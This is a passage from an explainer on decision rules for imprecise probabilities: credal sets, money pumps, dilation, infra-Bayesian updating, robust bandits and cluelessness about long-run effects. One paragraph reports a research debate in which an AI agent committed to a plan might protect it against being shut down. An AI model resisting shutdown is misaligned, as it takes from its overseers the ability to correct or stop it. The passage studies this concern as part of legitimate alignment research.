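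A defender of credal sets could add a rule that stops the agent from refusing both bets. The agent could value every bet at the midpoint of its probability range. A ticket that pays $100 on an event with a probability between 10% and 80% would then be worth exactly $45, but Elga objects that this brings back the precision that the agent's evidence did not support. Alternatively, each choice could narrow the credal set, so that refusing A removes the distributions that favour A, but then putting on a rain poncho would make the agent confident of rain.

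A more natural addition is a plan that commits an agent to taking B if it refuses A. Elga objects with two cases about Sally, who cares only about money. In one, she has just refused A, and in the other, nobody ever offered it to her. Her beliefs and the possible consequences of taking or refusing B are the same in both cases, so Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to take B in one and free to refuse it in the other. Resolute choice theorists reply that people who stick to their plans do better at getting what they want. Elga answers that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

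*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers another solution, on which it can be indeterminate whether an act is permissible. An act is determinately permissible if every distribution in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if every distribution forbids it. Otherwise its permissibility is indeterminate, as it is for refusing A and for refusing B. But no single distribution permits both refusals, so an agent that refuses both has definitely made a mistake, although it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. This agrees with Elga's verdict on the pair but gives the agent little guidance when B is offered.

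### A money pump

An agent that refuses Elga's bets misses a gain, while a money pump leaves the agent worse off than it started. Suppose an agent holds a sure 2.36. Someone offers to swap this for option 3 from the earlier table, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and then to swap option 3 for a sure 2.35. Option 3 is worth between 2.28 and 2.70, so the agent prefers neither side of either swap. The three permissive rules allow both swaps, and an agent that makes both loses 0.01 however the coin lands. A Γ-maximin agent keeps its 2.36, because the lower expectation of option 3 is 2.28.

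In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop after one swap, and the exploiter has then merely traded option 3 for 2.36. But he argues that the pump exposes a fault. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by then the 2.36 is gone and the agent does not prefer option 3 to 2.35. So the mistake must be the first swap, in which the agent gives up the 2.36. Whether that swap was rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so it was a mistake even if the agent then stops. Gustafsson infers a requirement of caution, which is that an agent should not give up an option if doing so could leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers.

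A cautious agent avoids the simple pump, but Gustafsson uses that caution to build another pump that forces the agent to lose. With the numbers from the coin example, the agent again starts with a sure 2.36 and gets up to four offers, each made only if it has refused the one before.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | a sure 2.35 |
| 2 | a sure 2.34 |
| 3 | option 3 |
| 4 | option 3 minus 0.01 |

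The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, which it may accept or refuse because it has no preference between 2.36 and option 3 minus 0.01. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with option 3 minus 0.01, but not with anything it prefers to option 3, so caution requires it to accept offer 3. Offer 2 then amounts to a choice between 2.34 and option 3, and the agent may take the 2.34. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with 2.34, but not with anything it prefers to 2.35, so caution requires it to accept offer 1. It ends with 2.35 when it could have kept 2.36.

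### Remembering what the agent passed up

The pump has interested people who ask what advanced AI agents will be like. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences must have a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another it could have followed. Wentworth had earlier defended such systems with the example of an agent that never trades mushroom pizza for anchovy or the reverse.

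Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues against Gustafsson that such an agent can stay safe just by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this policy, an agent that has given up 2.36 for option 3 will then refuse 2.35. The policy also stops the longer pump. An agent that refuses 2.35 will not later accept 2.34, so refusing is no longer risky and a cautious agent doesn't have to accept the first offer. The policy handles Elga's bets too, if it is applied to whole plans. An agent that refuses A passes up the sure 5 from taking both bets, so it must not end with 0, and it takes B.

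Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the policy ruled out B because B is worse than A, an option the agent turned down earlier, and so forced the agent to take C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every outcome still open would then be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have taken A.

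Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule. At each point the agent may pick any plan that it still finds acceptable and did not earlier rank below another plan that is still available. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a dominated plan, even if chance events intervene. The proofs for chance events assume that the agent's probabilities are precise and that the gaps in its preferences come from its values, so they do not directly cover credal sets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts the reply and compares it with Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's 2014 defence of imprecise probabilities. It adds that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to complete and coherent ones. Preferences based on a credal set meet this requirement, because any one distribution in the set would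 complete them.

The policy has drawbacks. The agent must keep a record of the options it has passed up and foresee what it will be offered. If an agent gave up 2.36 and then unexpectedly had to choose between 2.35 and 2.30, the policy as stated would forbid both. The agent must also treat identical choices differently depending on what it passed up earlier. An agent that never had the 2.36 may swap option 3 for 2.35, but one that gave up the 2.36 may not, even though the payoffs and beliefs are the same. Gustafsson therefore calls the passed-up option a sunk cost, which is the same objection Elga makes with Sally. The objection matters less if the aim is to predict what a capable agent will do, which is Thornley's question, because an agent can benefit from a policy whether or not the policy is philosophically justified.

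In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that do not resist shutdown, but an agent committed to a plan in which nobody presses its off button might protect that plan. Petersen answers that an agent offered the same options afresh might choose differently, so its choice did not reveal a preference. But Petersen agrees that incompleteness alone does not make an agent safe to shut down.

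### Avoiding free information

Γ-maximin avoids these pumps because its preferences are complete. It runs into trouble when the agent learns something between choices, as Seidenfeld showed in 2004. Suppose the chance of rain lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and a ticket's payout depends on the toss of a fair coin, independent of the weather. After heads, the ticket pays 1 if it rains, and after tails, it pays 1 if it stays dry. The agent can buy the ticket for 0.4 before the toss, or watch the toss and then either buy the ticket for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05.

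Before the toss, the ticket is worth 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, because p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5, so buying it for 0.4 gains 0.1. If the agent instead watches the toss and sees heads, the ticket pays only on rain. The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. The toss gives no information about rain, so the range stays at 0.25 to 0.75 and the ticket's lower expectation is 0.25. Buying it for 0.35 then scores −0.10, and the agent takes the 0.05 instead. The same happens after tails. An agent that looks ahead therefore expects 0.05 from watching and 0.1 from buying before the toss, so it buys before the toss. It turns down free information, even though waiting would also have lowered the ticket's price from 0.4 to 0.35. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) shows how to state this kind of foresight as an axiom on an agent's preferences between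 whole decision trees.

The best plan is to watch the toss and buy the ticket either way, which gains 0.15 under every distribution. The agent can see this, but it also knows that it would not carry out the plan. It lacks dynamic consistency, which means that after learning something, it may no longer want to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand.

If the agent does not look ahead, it can lose for certain. It buys the ticket for 0.4, watches the toss, and then sells the ticket for 0.3 because its lower expectation is now only 0.25. The agent has lost 0.1 regardless of the toss and the weather. An agent that foresees the offer of 0.3 refuses to buy the ticket, which avoids the loss but gives up an expected gain of 0.1.

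The probability that the ticket wins was exactly 0.5 and now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, whichever way the coin landed. Statisticians call this dilation. Some philosophers, such as Roger White, find it absurd that an agent should become less certain no matter what it learns, while James Joyce has defended it. Dilation is less strange than it looks, because the agent's view of the weather has not changed. The agent has learned which bet it holds, and so has lost the hedge between rain and no rain that made the ticket safe. The same kind of hedge is the reason Γ-maximin violates independence.

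After the toss, buying the ticket for 0.35 is worth between −0.10 and 0.40, so the permissive rules allow the agent either to buy or to take 0.05. They permit the best plan but do not require it. The result for Γ-maximin also depends on the coin being known to be fair. In *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005) let the chance of heads lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The ticket's lower expectation before the toss then falls to 0.45, so buying without watching the toss and watching it first are both worth 0.05, and the agent no longer has a reason to avoid watching.

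### Rectangular credal sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restoring dynamic consistency by requiring the credal set to be rectangular. For a given order of observations, a set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining any of its probabilities for the earlier observation with any of its conditional probabilities after each result. The set in the ticket example is not rectangular, because every distribution in it gives rain the same chance after heads as after tails. To make it rectangular, the agent must add distributions such as one that gives rain a chance of 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails.

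Under that distribution the ticket wins with probability 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, so before the toss the agent values it at 0.25 and refuses to pay 0.4 for it. It plans to watch the toss and then take 0.05, and it follows that plan. The agent is now consistent, but only because it has stopped using its knowledge that the coin is independent of the weather. It gains 0.05, although another plan gains 0.15 under every distribution in its original set.

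Rectangularity also makes the agent's beliefs depend on the order in which it expects to learn things. If it will learn about the weather before it sees the coin, the original set is already rectangular and the ticket is worth 0.5. Making the set rectangular suits an agent that suspects a link between the observations, but not one that has good evidence against a link.

### The infra-Bayesian update

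Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents begun by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps the original set and changes how the agent updates. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule in a simple form. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff f at

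λ E_μ[f] + b.

The agent ranks its choices by the lowest of these values, as under Γ-maximin. When it observes something, it keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation. It also calculates what its plan would have earned in the cases the observation rules out, weights this by their probability, and adds the result to b, whereas Bayes' rule would discard those cases.

Suppose the agent planned to watch the toss and buy the ticket either way, and the coin lands heads. If the chance of rain is p, the plan would have earned 1 − p − 0.35 after tails, and tails had a probability of one half, so the offset is 0.5 × (0.65 − p). The agent compares its two choices as follows:

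- Buying for 0.35 scores 0.5 × (p − 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.65 − p) = 0.15, whatever p is.
- Taking 0.05 scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (0.65 − p) = 0.35 − 0.5p, which is lowest at p = 0.75, where it is −0.025.

The agent buys the ticket, as planned. The offset preserves the hedge, because a high chance of rain helps the ticket after heads by exactly as much as it would have hurt the plan after tails. With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every choice, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

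A final step rescales the scores so that a payoff of 0 scores 0 and a payoff of 1 scores 1. This turns −0.025 into 0.05 and 0.15 into 0.4, without changing which choice is better. The 0.4 is what the ticket would gain if the chance of rain were 0.75. After tails, the ticket again scores 0.4, which is what it would gain if the chance of rain were 0.25. The agent thus acts as if it had learned something about the weather from the toss, although it knows that it has not.

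Critics can object that the agent cares about what can no longer happen. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent cannot affect what it would have earned after tails. Another agent with the same beliefs about rain but no earlier plan would take the 0.05. A defender can answer that the agent is completing a plan that was worth 0.15 under every distribution, while an agent that reconsiders after the toss gets 0.05. Anyone who accepts this answer has little reason to reject Thornley's policy, which also lets an agent's past decide between options whose consequences are the same.

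## Where are the rules used for AI agents and for choices with unknown long-run effects?

Designers of robust learning agents use Γ-maximin because they want the agent to guarantee itself some level of reward. Philosophers who write about the long-run effects of our acts mostly use maximality because they want to know whether any option is clearly better than another.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

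A standard learning agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world responds to its actions. Most guarantees about such agents assume that the true description is on the list. This assumption is hard to believe when the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. To do well against every strategy in the class, Bob may need a strategy from outside it. Alice's assumption about Bob is then false, and her guarantee no longer applies. Finding a general and natural class that contains the strategies its own learners use is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

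One response is to assume nothing about the world and try to do as well as the best policy in a fixed class. If the class is finite, regret (the reward the agent misses compared with a benchmark) grows with the square root of the number of policies, so this approach is useless when there are very many.

Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. Such a hypothesis gives each action a credal set over outcomes, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in that set. An agent can therefore have a true hypothesis about a world it could never fully describe.

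The precedent is the robust Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Aryal and colleagues cite two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, that replace these probabilities with sets of possible probabilities. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over these sets. In the basic model the agent knows the sets in advance, whereas Kosoy's learners must find out which sets are the true ones.

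### Robust bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among "arms", named after the levers of slot machines. In the robust version, an adversary first picks a true hypothesis from a list that the learner knows, without revealing which one it picked. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives to that arm.
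3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives a reward, which depends in a known way on the arm and the outcome.

An arm's value is its lower expectation under the true hypothesis. If V* is the highest value of any arm, regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward. The benchmark, T × V*, is the expected total reward that a Γ-maximin agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis from the start.

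*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is steady, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the averages but not the split. A learner that knew the averages could set the lights the same way at both crossings, because if it favoured the beach road, the worst case would be that everyone drives to the cinema.

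This benchmark is modest, since an agent can meet it and still earn less than it could have. Aryal and colleagues describe two arms that each pay 1 with a probability that may change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. A Γ-maximin agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 throughout, the agent has no regret by Kosoy's measure, although always pulling the first arm would have earned it an average of 0.3 more a round. E-admissibility and maximality permit either arm, since the first arm's expected advantage ranges from −0.5 to 0.3.

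Kosoy proved that for a broad class of hypotheses with a linear structure, a learner can keep its regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 units over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses that fit its observations, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the outcomes rule out some of the hypotheses on the list. It assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it also assumes that the most favorable hypothesis on the list is true, so it tries arms that a consistently pessimistic agent would avoid.

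Kosoy's result says nothing about how long the learner needs to compute its choices. Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which the computing time grows only polynomially. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. (The equations must also stay clear of solutions that barely touch the edge of the outcome ball.) The learner plays one arm x for a whole block of rounds, and chooses it by the score

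min over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)],

where r is the reward and p is large for outcomes unlike those seen so far. The extra term keeps unfamiliar outcomes from dragging the score down, so an arm looks good until the adversary shows otherwise. When a block's average outcome becomes unfamiliar enough, the learner records it and starts a new block, which happens only about log T times. Each block costs at most about λ and each round about 1/λ, so total regret is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T balances the two terms.

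Kosoy and Pathak had used blocks of fixed length and obtained a regret bound of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 units over a million rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. No learner can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where each arm has a single average reward. Earlier work had proved a square-root lower bound for those bandits.

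Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all distributions over a finite list), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations may multiply the arm by the outcome. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where that step is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most limiting, because credal sets are usually defined over a finite list of outcomes. This hardness result is about how the worst case grows with the size of the problem, so small problems may still be manageable.

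### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues ran an infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm pays better but none on whether the world is risky, and it takes the worst case over the two worlds. The Bayesian agents in the table have a prior probability for a risky world and always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

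| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. Each pull of the trap would then lower reward by an average of 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median run in the risky setting contains one such pull. In a safe world, avoiding the better arm lowers reward by 0.4 per pull, so a loss of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The agent rarely learns that a world is safe, because the arm it switches to gives the same rewards in both kinds of world.

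Over 100 pulls, an agent loses up to 960 by ignoring the trap in a risky world and 40 by avoiding it in a safe one. Avoiding the trap is therefore better on average once the chance of a risky world exceeds about 4%, and a Bayesian agent with a prior above that level would avoid it too. The loss of 609.6 comes from believing this chance is 1% when it is 99%. An agent that plans for the worst case cannot make that mistake, which is an advantage if nobody can say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%.

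The experiment shows that the program works and how much its caution worsens its performance. It does not test the case that motivates infra-Bayesianism, because every agent's hypotheses included the true world. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state does not change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Mogensen's argument from cluelessness

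People also face worlds that they cannot describe in full. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about the total consequences of our acts, meaning that we have no determinate view on whether they are good or bad. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies this to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 each. The nets look far better, but Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer them. The argument has four premises:

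1. Nearly all the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. Evidence about those effects is too thin to support a single probability distribution, so a rational donor has a credal set.
3. The set is wide enough to include a distribution on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
4. Maximality is plausible enough that we cannot rule it out.

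Mogensen supports the first premise with Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. For the second, he notes that saving children may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and that studies of this effect conflict. A larger population might strain resources or speed up innovation. He concedes that he cannot prove the third premise and rests it largely on intuition. He also thinks that the usual ranking of the charities is probably right, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating our uncertainty.

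*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to this choice, and the table below adapts them. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 0.3 with a wish and q with nets, where q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Donation | Saved child | Child with a wish | Future generations | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
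| Nets | 10 | 0 | 50 − 150q | 60 − 150q |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Nets do better in the near term, by 10 against 1. But their total value ranges from 45 to −60 depending on q, and it exceeds the other donation's total of 6 only when q is below 0.36. Since neither donation is better for every value of q, maximality permits either.

### The other rules on the same choice

Γ-maximin requires funding the wish rather than the nets, because the wish's lower expectation is 6 and the nets' is −60. The rule would even rank keeping the money, worth 5, above buying nets. Mogensen rejects it because such pessimism may be rationally permissible but is surely not required.

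E-admissibility and maximality agree on these two options, but they can disagree when a third is added. Mogensen suggests that if population growth is the worry, a family-planning programme should do more good than a wish. Suppose the programme is worth 150q − 42. It beats the wish when q is above 0.32, and nets beat the wish when q is below 0.36. At every value of q, at least one of the two beats the wish, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it, as it did option 5 on the coin, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range of q.

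If the donor can split the gift and each half does half the good, the total is 9 whatever q is, and maximality excludes the wish as well. Γ-maximin then requires the split. Splitting the gift helps only if one programme does well exactly where nets do badly, and Mogensen doubts that anyone can identify such a programme. A real family-planning programme would have unknown long-run effects of its own.

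### Does the argument reach work on AI risk?

Mogensen mentions raising awareness of dangers from artificial intelligence as one way to improve the far future directly. He expects that maximality will not make such work obligatory either, because nobody has good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aim.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) extends the argument from charities to beliefs about the long-term future in general. Its example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help or bind only the careful developers. Someone who has weighed all this may be unable to say whether a pause makes catastrophe more or less likely. As with the sweetened bet on heads, slightly more evidence for a pause, such as extra signatures on an open letter, need not settle the question. Research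 can fail to settle it for the same reason, if it resolves the tractable questions but the answer still depends on the others.

DiGiovanni claims that suspending judgment is a reasonable option, and that anyone who does so can choose among the permitted acts on other moral grounds, such as a duty to end present atrocities. DiGiovanni does not conclude that we are clueless about work on AI risk. The pause is only an illustration, and DiGiovanni is not confident that beliefs about it should be indeterminate enough to affect decisions.

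### Replies

Many critics think that a rule that permits the wish permits too much, and that this result discredits either maximality or the wide credal set. DiGiovanni answers that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. For example, no plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. If the rule gives little guidance when the goal is the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the problem may lie in the goal. This is a fair defence of the rule, but DiGiovanni thereby concedes the critics' main point, that the rule gives an impartial donor almost no guidance.

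Others would keep a single probability but revise it readily as new evidence comes in. In the example, the donor would choose nets with an average estimate of 0.35 for q and the wish with one of 0.37, so the donor needs a reason for the exact figure. Giving every value of q equal weight would produce an average of 0.45, but the result of equal weighting depends on how one describes the problem. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, the chance that a side is shorter than half a metre is 1/2 when every side length gets equal weight, but 1/4 when every face area does.

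Defenders of precise estimates also cite forecasters, whose exact probabilities for geopolitical events beat chance. DiGiovanni replies that this record may not carry over to the far future, where nobody has checked forecasts and tiny differences in probability determine which choice is better. This is a reason to doubt any particular estimate, but it does not show that acting on one is worse than choosing on other grounds.

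A third objection is that a few outlying distributions can stop maximality from ruling out an option. Suppose q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.37. Nets would be ahead by up to 39 and behind by at most 1.5, yet maximality would still permit the wish. If new evidence lowered the top of the range slightly, to 0.35, maximality would require nets. This is awkward for DiGiovanni, who accepts that the edges of a credal set are vague. A graded rule could favour nets more strongly as more of the range supports them, for instance by comparing midpoints. But comparing midpoints is open to Elga's objection that it brings back a precision the evidence did not support, and it can also violate independence.

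Kollin and colleagues keep the credal set but add a way to choose, called bracketing. The donor sets aside the effects it is clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the example, it cannot tell which donation is better for future generations, so it compares 10 with 1 and buys nets. This works only if nets could either help or harm those generations. In the published version, q starts at 0.3, so nets never help them. By the paper's definition, the wish is then better for future generations, and bracketing does not determine which donation to choose.

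The simplest method, "bottom-up" bracketing, drops each beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear. It can choose an option that gives a lower total benefit whatever happens. Suppose option a gives Ann 1 for certain and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option b gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under option a. The total is always 11 under option a and 20 under option b. But the comparison is unclear for Bob and Carol individually, so the method drops both and picks option a because it is better for Ann.

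Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer "top-down" bracketing, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly at least as good. Here that group is all three people, so the method picks b. Both methods can rank options in a circle, but they give a version for sequences of choices that avoids the resulting money pumps. They conclude that bracketing favours work on near-term problems over work on the far future.

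One objection to bracketing, suggested by the philosopher Brian Hedden's work, is that leaving future generations out of the comparison treats options that are incomparable for them as if they were equally good for them. Kollin and colleagues answer that this objection assumes a view of how reasons combine that is incompatible with bracketing.

Bracketing also depends on how finely the donor divides up the beneficiaries. If the saved child and future generations count as one group, it is unclear which option is better for that group. The donor then sets the group aside and considers only the child with a wish, so bracketing favors granting the wish. Kollin and colleagues call for a fine division, into short episodes of a life or small regions of space and time, which keeps the saved child separate from everyone who comes later.
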